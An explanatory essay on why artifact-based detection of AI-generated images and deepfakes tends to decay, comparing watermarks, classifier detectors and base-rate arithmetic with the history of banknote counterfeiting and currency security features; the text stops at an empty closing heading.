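# Why artifact-based detection of synthetic media tends to decay

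## Two kinds of evidence that something is fake

Synthetic media are images, video or audio that a generative AI model, called the generator, has made or substantially altered. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. People who need to tell such files from genuine recordings can look for faults that the generator left behind, or for a mark that a known party added on purpose so that others could check where the file came from. Most work on detection began with faults, but a detector that catches one generation of fakes this way often misses the next. Banknote printers and forgers have competed in the same way for far longer, so paper money is a good comparison.

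### A banknote and a photograph

Some time before 2008, counterfeiters in the United States began bleaching genuine $5 notes and printing $100 notes on the paper. According to The New York Sun's *$5 Bill Gets Colorful Makeover*, they were exploiting security features that were in the same place on both notes. One of these was the watermark, an image in the paper that is visible when the note is held up to a light. A cashier who checked a forged $100 this way would see a portrait in the right place, but it would be Lincoln's instead of Benjamin Franklin's. In *The New $5 Bill and Counterfeit Deterrence*, a 2008 fact sheet, the U.S. government told people to check that the watermark in a $100 note showed Franklin.

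Forged notes have ordinary faults too. The American Numismatic Society's online exhibition *How It Is Made, How It Moves* includes a bleached $1 note that feels too thin and still shows the outlines of the old printing. A forged $100 from another case, made on an inkjet printer, has stray cyan ink in the seal and uneven lines in the border.

A photograph posted on X on July 7, 2026, seemed to show the U.S. senator Mitch McConnell on life support. In *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI*, Payne (2026) listed its faults for the fact-checking site Lead Stories. Tubes and wires melted into the gown without connecting to anything, the skin looked like plastic, and the machines in the background had illogical shapes. Payne also ran the file through OpenAI's checking tool, which found a SynthID watermark, a signal hidden in the content itself that a matching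 detector can read. Google developed SynthID, and OpenAI now uses it too. The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* adds that the watermark survived screenshots on Reddit and X.

So a checker can examine both the note and the picture for faults and check whether each carries the right mark.

The stray cyan ink and the melted tubes are artifacts, meaning unintended traces of how someone made the fake. Some are visible, and others show up only in measurements. An artifact-based detector is any person, rule or trained program that calls an item fake because it finds such traces. The watermarks, by contrast, are issuer-controlled features, meaning marks that an issuer adds on purpose so that others can check where an item came from. An issuer is the party that makes the item and decides what marks it carries, such as a central bank, a camera maker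 or an AI company.

Positive evidence is a sign that an item is what it is claimed to be, such as a feature that is hard to copy. Negative evidence is a sign that it is not, such as a fault or a missing feature. An artifact can only be negative evidence, but a feature the issuer controls can be either. Franklin's face in the paper is positive evidence that a note is a $100, and Lincoln's face is negative evidence. The SynthID mark is negative evidence if the claim is "this is a photograph of McConnell in hospital" and positive evidence if the claim is "this came from OpenAI's tools".

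When a detector finds no faults in a file, the file is more likely to be genuine, but how much more depends on how likely the detector was to catch a fake of that sort. Nobody knows how likely that is when the fake comes from a generator that is new to the detector. In *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, a review of the field, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) go slightly too far when they warn that a failure to find manipulation is not evidence of authenticity, since the file may come from such a generator.

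Apparent faults also turn up in real pictures. On July 12, five days after the fake, McConnell's office released a photograph of him in a rehabilitation facility, holding a newspaper. People on X pointed to the blurry newsprint as proof of AI. For *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release*, McCullough (2026) asked two forensics experts, who found no sign of AI generation. One of them, Matthew Stamm of Drexel University, said the blur was a normal effect of resolution, distance, viewing angle and the compression that most cameras apply.

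### Who controls the signal

The faker controls the artifacts, at least once somebody has pointed them out. If officials announce that fake notes have cyan ink in the seal, cashiers can look for it, but forgers also learn what to fix. As the National Research Council wrote in *Counterfeit Deterrent Features for the Next-Generation Currency Design* (1993), a counterfeiter does not need an exact copy, "only one good enough to pass once". With AI images, the person posting the fake may not have to fix anything, because the company behind the generator already wants to remove defects such as plastic-looking skin to give its customers better pictures.

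The issuer controls the feature. The New York Sun reported that the U.S. government had not planned to redesign the $5 note but decided to because of the bleaching. It replaced the Lincoln watermark with two watermarks of the numeral 5 and moved the security thread. Larry Felix, then director of the Bureau of Engraving and Printing, said officials wanted the new note to scream "I am a five." The government could make these changes without knowing what mistakes any particular forger was making.

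An issuer cannot change what it has already released. Old $5 notes, for example, stayed legal tender after 2008. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem for AI watermarks. Google can update the decoder, the program that reads the mark, at any time. The encoder, which writes the mark, is much harder to change, because images marked by the old version are already in circulation and the decoder must still recognize them. Weaknesses in an old version can therefore persist after Google replaces it.

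### Resisting forgery and resisting removal

The attack a mark has to resist depends on whether it is put on genuine items or on AI output. A mark on genuine items, such as a banknote's watermark, has to resist forgery. Nobody who holds a real $100 bill gains by removing the watermark, but a counterfeiter gains by putting a convincing one on something else. The same is true of a signed record that a camera attaches to a photograph to show where it came from. A mark on AI output, such as a SynthID watermark, has to resist removal, because a person who wants to pass that output off as a photograph would like the mark gone.

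The two goals can require opposite designs. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) distinguish fragile watermarks, which become invalid after mild changes to the content, from robust ones, which withstand certain modifications. A fragile watermark can help show that an original is unaltered, but it would be useless on a deepfake, because one crop or filter would erase the evidence. California's AI Transparency Act, by contrast, calls for AI companies' marks to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible. Young and colleagues think current technology cannot meet that standard.

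A missing mark also means different things in the two cases. Every genuine $100 note of the current design has a watermark of Franklin, so a note of that design without one is suspect. A picture without an AI mark might be a real photograph, the output of a generator that adds no mark, or a marked image that has lost its mark. After U.S. forces seized the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact examined an AI-made picture of Maduro being led from a plane. Google's image search detected the SynthID mark in some circulating copies but not in others, possibly because people had cropped, filtered or re-photographed those others.

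Coverage is the share of items of a given kind that carry a readable mark. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) reports that 36 of 200 images on X from OpenAI's generator GPT-Image-2, or 18%, had a readable SynthID watermark. OpenAI was still introducing the mark at the time, so the figure is probably a low point. None of the 200 had signed records attached, because X strips that data from uploads. McCullough also ran the real McConnell photograph through the OpenAI and Google tools, and neither found a mark. That is consistent with a real photograph, but with coverage this low, it would have been weak evidence without the forensic analysis.

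Marks on AI output also need some resistance to forgery. *Reject and Report* (2026), a paper on watermark design, points out that someone who can forge an AI mark can put it on an authentic photograph to discredit it. This adds to what researchers call the liar's dividend, the benefit that dishonest people get from being able to dismiss real evidence as fake. Young and colleagues describe a version of the attack that needs no forgery. The attacker uses an AI tool to change an insignificant detail in a real photograph, and the tool adds its mark. The mark is accurate, but a crude checker that reports only "AI-generated or modified" will make the photograph seem fake.

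### How generators and classifiers learn

A generator is a neural network, a large collection of adjustable numbers that turns an input, often random noise plus a written description, into an image. Developers supply many real pictures and a measure of how far the network is from producing similar ones, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers a little at a time to shrink that gap. The network learns what skin looks like through this process rather than from rules someone wrote.

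Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced a method in which the measuring device is itself a detector. They trained two networks together. The generator turned random noise into images. The other network, the discriminator, received a mixture of real and generated images and gave each one a probability of being real. Training alternated between the two:

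1. Adjust the discriminator so that it gives real images higher probabilities and generated ones lower.
2. Adjust the generator so that the discriminator makes more mistakes about its images.

Early on, the discriminator easily identifies the generated images because they look so different from the real ones. But each success also provides information about what the generator should change. The paper compares the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. In theory, the contest ends with fakes that no classifier can tell from the training pictures.

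Many later generators use diffusion, which doesn't rely on a second network that tries to spot fakes. Developers add noise to real pictures and train a network to remove it. The trained network can then gradually turn pure noise into a new picture. The goal is still an image that resembles the training data.

The detectors that companies and researchers use on suspect files are mostly classifiers, closely related to the discriminator. A developer trains a network on files labeled "real" and "fake", adjusting it to give fakes higher scores than real files, and then tests it on files it has not seen. The network learns whatever separates the two groups, which need not be what makes a file fake. Jia and colleagues note that the difference may come from how someone handled the files or built the collection. If all the real images were JPEGs and all the fakes were PNGs, the network could do very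 well in testing by learning to distinguish the two formats.

### Counting a detector's mistakes

Suppose a detector scores 1,000 files, 10 of them fake, by how suspicious they are. One way to judge the detector is by its AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that it scores a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine file. Pairing each of the 10 fakes with each of the 990 genuine files gives 9,900 pairs, and the AUC is the share of pairs in which the fake has the higher score, with ties counting half. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

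AUC measures only the ranking. To act on a score, someone has to choose a threshold above which a file counts as fake. The true positive rate is then the share of fakes that the detector correctly flags, and the false positive rate is the share of genuine files that it wrongly flags. If every fake scored 0.3 and every genuine file 0.1, the AUC would be a perfect 1, but a threshold of 0.5 would catch none of the fakes. In tests for *REALIS* (2026), a dataset for studying AI image detection, three of the detectors flagged less than 1% of real images, while another, called Effort, flagged between 52% and 59% at the same default threshold of 0.5.

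Now give the classifier a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, which sounds respectable. Rounded to whole files, the counts are:

| | Called fake | Called genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake files | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Genuine files | 50 | 940 | 990 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

Of the roughly 59 files that the detector flags, 9 are fake. About five out of six flags are wrong because the 5% false-positive rate applies to so many genuine files. With 500 fakes and 500 genuine files, the same detector would flag 450 fakes and 25 genuine files, and about 95% of its flags would be right. A detector tested on a set that is half fake will therefore look far more trustworthy than it would be on a news feed.

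The general rule, where *p* is the share of all files that are fake, is:

share of flagged files that are fake = (*p* × true positive rate) ÷ (*p* × true positive rate + (1 − *p*) × false positive rate)

When fakes are rare, the false positive rate largely determines what share of flagged files are fake. Jia and colleagues calculate that cutting that rate to 1%, with the other figures unchanged, would make about 48% of the flagged files fake. Their calculation assumes that 1% of all files are fake, a share that *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors that combine several others, treats as plausible for synthetic images in a general stream of content. At that share, only 13% of the alerts from the study's combined detector would be correct, compared with 57% for a single detector with about a ninth of the false positive rate.

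The same arithmetic applies to watermarks. Gowal and colleagues compared watermarking systems at a false positive rate of 0.1%, which would mean about one false alarm among the 990 genuine files. If the 10 fakes carried readable marks at the 18% rate from X, a watermark reader would detect about two of them. Two in three alerts would be correct, compared with one in six for the classifier, but the reader would miss the other eight fakes.

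## Lists of known fakes in nineteenth-century America

Before the Civil War, most American paper money came from private banks, and each bank chose its own designs. The country had three banks in 1787. By 1864 about 1,600 banks were issuing notes, according to an estimate Dillistin quotes in *Bank note reporters and counterfeit detectors* (1949). Many banks had several designs for a single denomination, and some issued many denominations. The Union Bank of Portsmouth, New Hampshire, issued notes for every whole number of dollars from 1 to 10, plus 15, 20 and 100. By 1860 there were more than ten thousand kinds of note, according to the historian Stephen Mihm in *A Nation of Counterfeiters* (2007), so no shopkeeper could know what all of them should look like.

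Forgers therefore had little need to copy anything accurately. In 1859 the New York bankers Gwynne & Day counted nearly 4,000 kinds of fraudulent note in circulation, of which only a little over 200 imitated a real one. They sold a book describing genuine notes, so they had a reason to stress how few fakes resembled one. Most of the fakes that didn't imitate a real note had started as notes of failed banks, which were worthless but well engraved. A forger replaced the failed bank's name with that of a sound one. Dillistin illustrates a $5 note of the Central Bank of Tennessee that a forger had turned into a note of the Central Bank of Cherry Valley, New York. It shows soldiers sheltering behind cotton bales at the Battle of New Orleans. Forgers also "raised" genuine notes by changing the denomination, for example from $1 to $10, much as later counterfeiters did with bleached $5 notes.

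BackStory's *Fakin' It*, a radio segment with Mihm, reports that in some places counterfeits made up as much as 30% of the money. But not everyone who spent a fake believed it was real. In 1816 a judge warned a jury against the common belief that a person who received a counterfeit had a right to pass it on. In BackStory's *Segment from Bridge for Sale*, Mihm says that anything worked as money as long as it kept changing hands. The 30% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often people failed to spot a fake.

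### The counterfeit detectors

Since nobody could learn all the genuine notes, publishers sold lists of the fakes. Gilbert and Dean, who ran a Boston newspaper, issued a single sheet in 1805 and a twelve-page pamphlet in June 1806. They told readers they could recognize a counterfeit $10 note of a bank in Wiscasset, Maine, by the missing windows on a workshop near the ship. By July they had to print a three-page postscript of new fakes.

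Mahlon Day, a New York printer of children's books, made the list a regular publication in 1826. The earliest issue described in the American Numismatic Society's *Mahlon Day's Originary Counterfeit Detecter, 1828* is from April 14, 1828. Its first page gave the going rates for different banks' notes, since many traded below face value, and the other three listed more than 800 fraudulent notes. Day described a fake $20 from the Charleston branch of the Bank of the United States as shorter and "fainter than the genuine, particularly the eagle". Other entries gave little more than a denomination and a date. One of these, for a $2 note of the Merchants' Bank dated March 1, 1826, matched a note in the Society's collection that the Society had not regarded as a counterfeit until then.

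John Thompson, a Wall Street broker, began publishing a list of known fakes in January 1842 and by 1855 claimed a circulation of 100,000. The Library of Congress' *For the Latest on Counterfeit Money* gives some of his entries. A shopkeeper could recognize one fake note from the Chesapeake Bank in Maryland because the forger had left the final "e" off "Chesapeake". Thompson described a fake from the Lancaster Bank in Pennsylvania as "a first rate imitation of genuine, but coarse", which would have helped only readers who knew how fine the real engraving was. Mihm jokes about how vague the typical entry was.

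The lists went out of date quickly. In 1841 the publisher of Bicknell's detector in Philadelphia warned on the cover that the copy would be "of no value" once the next one appeared. Gwynne & Day reported at least ten new spurious notes a week in 1859, so a monthly subscriber could be missing about forty by the time the next issue came. More frequent updates cost more. Sheldon's detector in Chicago cost $1 a year for monthly issues in 1853 and $4 for two issues a week. Another Philadelphia publisher, John Van Court, attached a notice of new forgeries to each monthly issue, and the detector grew thicker over the years, according to the Library Company of Philadelphia's *Counterfeit Prevention and Detection*. Some of the growth in detectors may have been padding. A rival complained in 1859 that about 40 of the 66 "new" counterfeits in one issue of Peterson's detector were old.

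A note's absence from a list of known fakes was weak evidence that it was good. When the geologist Charles Lyell offered several dollar notes as a deposit at a Philadelphia library in January 1842, the woman at the counter looked them up in a twice-monthly counterfeit detector. She thought they were as good as any others, but would lend the books only if Lyell promised to take the same notes back later and pay her in cash.

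The lists could also lead people to refuse genuine notes. One publisher's entire advice on $50 and $100 notes of the Bank of New York was "Refuse All". That rule catches every fake, but it also rejects every genuine note. Dillistin takes it as a hint to have the bank check the notes. The Shoe and Leather Bank sued Thompson for libel after Thompson reported counterfeits of its $50 and $100 notes and wrote that the bank's own officers were unsure which were good. The bank complained that people had begun refusing its money. Hoyt Sherman, an Iowa banker in the 1850s, remembered fakes so close to the original that the issuing bank had to recall the whole denomination and print it from a new plate.

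### Did counterfeiters use the lists?

A forger might well buy a detector, read what was wrong with the last batch and fix it. The Historic New Orleans Collection's *A Nation of Counterfeiters*, a web page that shares its title with Mihm's book, says that counterfeiters benefited from detectors more often than merchants did, but it gives no example.

The complaints from the period are not much better as evidence. In 1843 a man signing himself "A Struggling Dealer" wrote to the New York Herald that the detectors helped counterfeiters, but his reason was that shopkeepers who relied on them grew careless. John S. Dye, a publisher who had brought out a rival kind of guide in 1855, told an audience in 1856 that a Philadelphia counterfeiter had thought of describing fakes and that counterfeiters had profited from it ever since.

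The most plausible case is Thompson's *Autographical Counterfeit Detector*, a supplement with copies of more than 1,500 bank officers' signatures. Dillistin is surprised that anyone published it, since it must have been so useful to forgers, and the Library Company of Philadelphia reports that many observers thought it helped forgers more than businessmen. They may well be right, but the supplement would have helped by giving forgers real signatures to copy, not by identifying mistakes for them to correct. None of these accounts describes a counterfeiter who read about a fault and removed it from the next plate, the way some deepfake makers later corrected a published fault.

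There is better evidence that counterfeiters changed their methods. A New York bank teller wrote in 1853 that people often detected and announced a newly engraved counterfeit before its makers had passed enough copies to pay the printer. According to the teller, forgers had therefore turned to altering real notes, which took only chemicals, good glue and scissors. Dye also saw a shift to altered and spurious notes, but attributed it to the improved engraving on genuine ones. Alteration was not new, since Gilbert and Dean had listed raised notes in 1806. Still, each newly altered note was missing from existing lists, so the lists would have gone out of date even if counterfeiters had never read them.

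### Learning the genuine note

Dye's rival guide, the *Bank Note Plate Delineator* of 1855, described the genuine notes of about 1,200 banks. Dye said that publishers who listed fakes could only "cry thief after the goods have been stolen". With his guide, a reader handed a $5 note showing the Battle of New Orleans could look up the bank and see that its genuine $5 note had a different picture, even if the forger had altered the note that morning. In 1857 J. Tyler Hodges copied the book almost exactly, including Dye's misprint "Central Bakk".

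These books also went out of date as banks introduced new notes, and Hodges' had reached its tenth edition by November 1862. But a forger could not make them outdated just by inventing another fake. Their main weakness was against close copies, because a brief description of the picture would fit a good counterfeit as well as the original.

Laban Heath, a Boston publisher, tried to deal with close copies by teaching people how to examine the engraving, in guides that first appeared in 1864. In the 1878 edition of *Heath's Infallible Counterfeit Detector at Sight*, he called this the opposite of "the old system", under which people had to learn each counterfeit to detect it. No two counterfeits of different denominations were alike, but genuine notes shared the same kinds of machine work and fine engraving. People who learned to recognize these features could apply that knowledge to fakes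 nobody had seen before.

Heath told readers to use a microscope and begin with features that were hard to make by hand. A ruling machine produced the fine parallel lines that shaded the letters. Readers could count these lines on a genuine note, but they were usually broken or uneven on a counterfeit. A geometrical lathe cut the looping patterns around the numerals. Heath advised following the lines outward from the center of a pattern, because hand-cut imitations looked blurred and dotted where the lines crossed. The Treasury let Heath print parts of real notes from the original dies for comparison, with a line across each one to prevent misuse.

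This was a search for positive evidence, and it worked as long as forgers engraved less well than the government. Heath's own book describes an exception, a counterfeit $5 note of the Traders National Bank of Chicago. Heath admitted that its engraving was better in many respects than the original's, and the note was liable to fool experts.

In a short introduction more modest than the book's title, George Casilear, who ran the Treasury's engraving bureau, wrote that no safeguard was entirely beyond the counterfeiter's skill, since "what one man can produce, another can imitate". The government had therefore adopted a special paper with a narrow band of short blue fibers and kept control of the supply. Casilear expected the government to switch to a different paper if anyone made a dangerous imitation or got hold of a large quantity of the original. By his account, only the $50 and $500 notes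 in the 1869 series had been counterfeited, and the government had replaced both.

Elsewhere in the book, Heath says that forgers had already made a good imitation of the special paper and that the country was "flooded" with fake notes. Both writers had reasons to exaggerate. Casilear was defending the Treasury's work, and Heath was selling a counterfeit detector and a pocket microscope to go with it. But the two accounts agree that a feature that is hard to copy may not stay that way. Casilear's answer was to replace it, as central banks still do with modern security features.

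### Fewer designs and a national police force

The federal government began issuing its own paper money during the Civil War, and in 1863 Congress created a system of national banks, whose notes had standard designs. Starting in 1866, a 10% federal tax drove the notes of state-chartered banks out of circulation. National bank notes still carried the names of individual banks, but a $5 note from one looked much like a $5 note from another. The larger edition of Heath's guide covered nine denominations of federal notes, or greenbacks, and nine of national bank notes, so readers had 18 designs to learn instead of more than ten thousand.

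This change alone removed much of the forgers' advantage. About 95% of the kinds of fake in Gwynne & Day's count did not imitate a genuine note, so they depended on people not knowing what the genuine note looked like. Once everyone handled the same few designs, such fakes would stand out without a list or a microscope. According to Heath, raising also became less common, though he still warned in his advertisements of $1 greenbacks that forgers had turned into tens. Gwynne & Day counted kinds of fake, not how many of each were in circulation, so the 95% figure cannot show how much the total value of fake money fell.

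In January 1866 the publisher of Hodges' detector ended its weekly edition, explaining that the spread of national banks had reduced both counterfeiters' opportunities and the need for a weekly list. The publisher had little reason to invent a decline in demand for its own product. Thompson's reporter became a bank directory and eventually the newspaper *American Banker*. Some demand remained, however, and Dye was still publishing a *Government Counterfeit Detector* in the late 1870s.

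Policing changed at about the same time. Earlier in the century, banks had often paid for it themselves. The Philadelphia Bank gave a constable $15 for an arrest in 1809 and sent its cashier to testify at trials. Many forgers worked out of easy reach, on a road in Quebec just across the border. According to BackStory, the engravers, printers and signers there supplied false notes to places as far away as Georgia. The Treasury founded the Secret Service in 1865 to pursue counterfeiters across the country.

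No figures separate the effects of these changes, but the fall in the number of designs probably did the most against crude and altered notes, while policing mattered more against the best copies. The effect of better checking is harder to judge, because nobody recorded how many shopkeepers followed Heath's instructions or how many fakes they caught. The Secret Service arrested the counterfeiters of the Traders National Bank note, which could fool experts, and seized their plates, presses and stock. More than $200,000 of the notes was still in circulation when Heath wrote about the arrests.

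## Security features in modern banknotes

The Dutch central bank's first notes, issued in 1814, had four security features, one of which was the handwriting. The first euro notes had between 26 and 37, depending on who counted, according to *Banknote design for retailers and public* (de Heij, 2010). Central banks don't expect shoppers to know them all, and divide the features into three layers according to who checks them. The public checks by sight and touch, while shops and commercial banks also use lamps and machines. The central bank has its own sorting machines, which can check for features it has never announced.

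### One feature from each layer

The security thread in a U.S. note is meant for the public to check. It is a strip of metal-coated polyester, less than two millimeters wide, inside the paper. The thread is visible only when light passes through the note, such as when someone holds it up to a window. A copier doesn't reproduce the thread because it records light reflected off the surface. Copiers also can't reproduce the color-shifting patches on some notes. A copy shows the patch's color from one angle and stays that color when tilted.

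Shops can check banknotes with an ultraviolet lamp. Most commercial paper contains whiteners that glow under the lamp, but U.S. banknote paper has none, and many other countries add fibers or inks that glow in chosen colors. A copier matches how a note looks in ordinary light, which reveals neither property. However, the lamp can make a genuine note look fake or a fake one look genuine. The National Research Council warned that a genuine note may glow after being washed, because detergents also contain whiteners, and de Heij reports that some forgers' ultraviolet features look better than the real ones.

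Central banks keep the third layer secret, so the best example is a feature that is no longer part of it. The ISARD, a printed pattern from the 1970s, was originally for machines to read. Euro notes now use it as an area of raised lines that anyone can scratch with a fingernail. A flat copy can show the lines but not their height. Ultraviolet features also began as a check for central banks in the 1970s and reached shops around 1985. A central bank can also add features meant for the public to a note and announce them only after forgers have imitated the others.

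The Dutch central bank once reasoned that three features per group of users were enough. If a forger has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reproducing each feature well, and the three are independent, the chance of reproducing all three well is one in a billion. But the features are unlikely to be independent, since a forger with the money and equipment to imitate one probably has a better chance of imitating the next. The calculation also holds only if somebody checks all three features, because the forger's chance against a cashier who checks one is still 1 in 1,000.

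### What cheap copying changed

Until the 1980s, making passable notes took skilled printers and expensive equipment, so counterfeiting operations were large enough for the police to trace. Color copiers, scanners and inkjet printers then made counterfeiting possible for almost anyone. According to the National Academies' *Background and Motivation for the Study*, digital equipment accounted for less than 1% of the counterfeit notes detected in the United States in 1995 and 54% in 2005. A person with a home computer could print a few notes occasionally, with little chance of being caught. In 2005 counterfeiters passed about $56 million in fake notes inside the country, while the authorities seized only about $15 million. Abroad, where makers of fake dollars still tended to run large operations, counterfeiters passed about $5 million and the authorities seized $20 million.

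The change was less complete elsewhere. De Heij reports that about 80% of the counterfeits found in the Netherlands in 2009 still came from offset printing presses.

Heath had taught readers to examine fine engraving with a microscope, but it offered little protection against scanners. *Detection and Deterrence of Counterfeiting of Valuable Documents* (2004) points out that designs that were laborious to reproduce on an engraved plate were easy to copy with an accurate scanner and a good color printer. The U.S. government began adding features in 1990 with the thread and microprinting, lettering so small that it looks like a thin line to the naked eye. In 1996 it gave the $100 note its first major redesign since 1928. Over the following years it added watermarks, color-shifting ink and new colors, in combinations that varied by denomination.

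Microprinting worked because most copiers of the time could not resolve such small letters, but by 1993 the National Research Council was warning that machines coming onto the market could. A sharper copier doesn't help with the security thread, which shows when light passes through the note, because the copier still records only reflected light. Features that rely on the copying tool being imprecise become less effective as the tool improves. Requiring a different physical process can make a feature last longer, although a forger may still find another way to imitate it.

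The total value of fakes passed in the United States stayed fairly steady through all this, usually around $40 million to $50 million a year. The steady total could mean that the redesigns prevented a much larger increase in home-printed notes, or that counterfeiters with inkjet printers simply replaced those with presses.

### Controls inside the copier

Central banks also got manufacturers to build controls into copying tools. Many notes, including euro notes, have a background pattern of small rings, nicknamed the EURion constellation. A color copier that recognizes the pattern refuses to copy the note. A digital watermark hidden in the design has the same effect on scanners, home printers and image-editing programs such as Adobe Photoshop. *The Canadian Journey* (Moxley, Meubus and Brown, 2010) describes both an anti-copier feature and a digital watermark on the Canadian notes first issued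 in 1986. Machines that could read them took some time to come into wide use.

This kind of feature prevents some fakes but doesn't help anyone recognize one. It works only on equipment whose makers cooperate, much as a watermark on AI images depends on the company that runs the generator. *Statistics pertaining to counterfeit Canadian currency*, from the RCMP, Canada's national police force, suggests that counterfeits still get past it. In 2014, more than 99% of the counterfeits the RCMP recorded came from inkjet or toner printers. In 2025, about 62% came from offset presses, which don't have the software that copiers use to block banknote copying. These figures include stocks that police seized before anyone spent them, so a few big print runs could account for much of the change.

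Designers can also add features that create visible flaws when a banknote is copied, which the National Research Council called "active" features. For example, a pattern of very fine lines can interfere with the grid of points that a scanner samples, producing bands that appear on the copy but not on the original. The issuer intends these bands, but they are still an artifact because the forger doesn't. They also depend on the scanner's resolution, so this kind of feature can become less effective as scanners improve, just as microprinting can.

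### Canada's surge in counterfeits

The Bank of Canada spent 16 years and millions of dollars developing a foil patch that shifted from gold to green. It put the patch on its $50 note in December 1989 and then on its other high denominations. Counterfeiting fell immediately, which the bank attributed to the patch.

The patch protected these notes for most of the 1990s. Then in 2001 counterfeit $100 notes with high-quality paper, fluorescent elements and a copy of the patch began turning up in shops between Windsor and Montréal. Investigators eventually found more than 60,000 of them. Many shopkeepers returned to the old advice to "Refuse All". At the peak, about 10% of Canadian retailers had signs saying they would not take any $100 notes.

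A new $10 note came out the same year, and it did worse. The Bank had planned to print it on a layer of polymer between two sheets of paper, but the owner of the technology withdrew its offer in December 1999. The Bank used cotton paper instead and printed three shiny maple leaves in place of the watermark-like image that the polymer would have carried. The new features were too easy to imitate, and in 2004 there were 1,292 counterfeit $10 notes per million genuine ones.

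The Bank issued better-protected $100, $20 and $50 notes during 2004. They had a holographic stripe, a watermark, a color-shifting thread and a number that was complete only when light passed through the note and joined the marks on its two sides. The $10 and $5 notes got the more advanced features in 2005 and 2006. Figures from the Bank and the RCMP show what happened to counterfeiting:

| Year | Counterfeits passed | Per million genuine notes |
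|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 552,700 | 470 |
| 2005 | 402,568 | 326 |
| 2006 | 287,088 | 221 |
| 2009 | 66,687 | 45 |
| 2010 | 53,536 | 35 |
| 2014 | 62,418 | 36 |
| 2024 | 22,478 | 9 |

The Bank of Canada counted only 21,200 counterfeits in 1992. The counterfeiting rate fell from 470 in 2004 to 133 by July 2007, and the RCMP noted that the decline coincided with the arrival of the striped notes. The Bank had hoped to get the rate below 100 by 2009. It was 45 that year (Bank of Canada, 2014) and 35 in 2010 (Bank of Canada, *Information on the prevalence of counterfeiting in Canada*, 2020).

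The timing of the fall in counterfeiting fits the new features, but they may not account for all of it. The strategy the Bank adopted in 2002 also included training retailers, pressing police and prosecutors to take counterfeiting seriously, and removing old notes from circulation. The Bank of Canada's *Annual Report 2006* credited the new notes along with police raids, stricter courts and better checking in shops. The special police teams for counterfeiting can't explain the early part of the fall, because the government announced them only in May 2007, when the rate had already halved.

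New features also don't make old notes harder to copy. Moxley and colleagues report that nearly three-quarters of the counterfeits still turning up after the initial fall imitated older series. A spate of fakes in 2002 and 2003 even imitated a series that had long been out of use. So the new features could reduce the total number of counterfeits only as new notes replaced the old ones and people stopped accepting the old ones without question.

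Counterfeiters soon copied the striped notes too. In 2008 they passed more than 63,700 copies of the new $100, mostly in Toronto and Montréal, according to the Bank of Canada's *Affidavit Regarding the prevalence and impact of counterfeiting in Canada* (2025). That was about as many as in the 2001 episode, and the note had been out for only four years. The overall counterfeiting rate still kept falling, which suggests that the other measures were helping.

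Better evidence for security features comes from the polymer notes the Bank began issuing in 2011. Central Banking's *Counterfeiting rate 'extremely low' for Canadian polymer notes* puts their counterfeiting rate at 0.56 per million, at a time when polymer made up 75% of notes in circulation. The rate for all notes was far higher in every year in the table, so nearly all the counterfeits must have been copies of the remaining paper notes. The same police, courts and shopkeepers dealt with both kinds, so they can't easily explain such a large gap. Part of the gap may exist because forgers had had less time to work on polymer and could still copy paper notes. But the new material probably made a large difference, at least for the first few years.

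The low rates may not last. Counterfeiters passed 42,204 notes in Canada in 2025, up 88% from 2024. The Bank of Canada put the 2024 rate at 9 per million, against a target of 30. If the number of genuine notes stayed about the same, the 2025 rate would be roughly 17. An RCMP spokesperson told CCentral (2026) that the increase appeared to be continuing. The RCMP publishes counts by denomination, not series, so it isn't clear how many of these counterfeits imitated polymer notes.

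### Imitation and renewal

The euro's rate is also low. The ECB's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026) reports that 444,000 counterfeits were withdrawn from circulation in 2025, or 14 per million genuine notes. The rate was 18 in 2024, according to Currency News.

Counterfeiting rates per million notes can make a currency look safer than it is for the people who use it. Currency News' *PPM Gives False Sense of Security About Counterfeiting* explains that the calculation counts every genuine note in existence, including those that never change hands. De Heij cites a 2010 ECB estimate that people were hoarding about two-thirds of euro notes by value. If hoarding increases, the rate can fall while a shopkeeper's chance of receiving a fake stays the same.

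Counterfeiters imitate security features when people check for them. The National Academies report that people who handle dollars abroad generally examine them more carefully than Americans do, so counterfeiters there have needed high-quality paper, traditional printing and reasonable imitations of the security features. Large producers have worked in places including Colombia, Bulgaria and North Korea. The U.S. government has accused North Korea of making the best-known fake $100 notes, called "supernotes" because of their quality. Seizures of fake dollars abroad fell from $350 million in 1995 to $20 million in 2005, which the National Academies credit to police work and diplomacy rather than to the notes' security features.

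Central banks therefore keep replacing their notes. The United States has aimed for a new design every 7 to 10 years. Canada's series used to last about 15 years. The Bank of Canada (2026) unveiled its latest note, a vertical $20, in September. The ECB is preparing a third series of euro notes and shortlisted two themes in 2023, European culture and "rivers and birds". New series are slow to produce. The ECB started work on its second series in 2003, when it expected a new series to last about seven years, but the first of those notes didn't reach the public until 2013.

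Renewal also costs money, though the notes themselves account for less of the expense than one might expect. Canada's first polymer notes cost 23 cents each, compared with 10 cents for paper notes, but they last about four times as long, so they are cheaper per year of use. The Bank of Canada spent close to $20 million developing the first polymer series, and banks, shops and operators of vending and gaming machines spent an estimated $100 million adjusting their equipment to accept it.

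De Heij doubts that all this replacement is necessary. German mark notes from 1948 lasted about 40 years, and most of the features on a "new" note are old techniques, such as watermarks, which papermakers in Bologna were making in 1282. De Heij also lists reasons for a new series that are unrelated to forgery, such as a new governor's signature or keeping the central bank's designers in practice. By 2010, de Heij thought no new copying technology comparable to photography or the color copier was on the way. But forgers with enough time and money had imitated the existing features of the Canadian $100 notes of 2001 and 2008 well enough for people to accept the fakes, without relying on a new technology.

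### How people check notes

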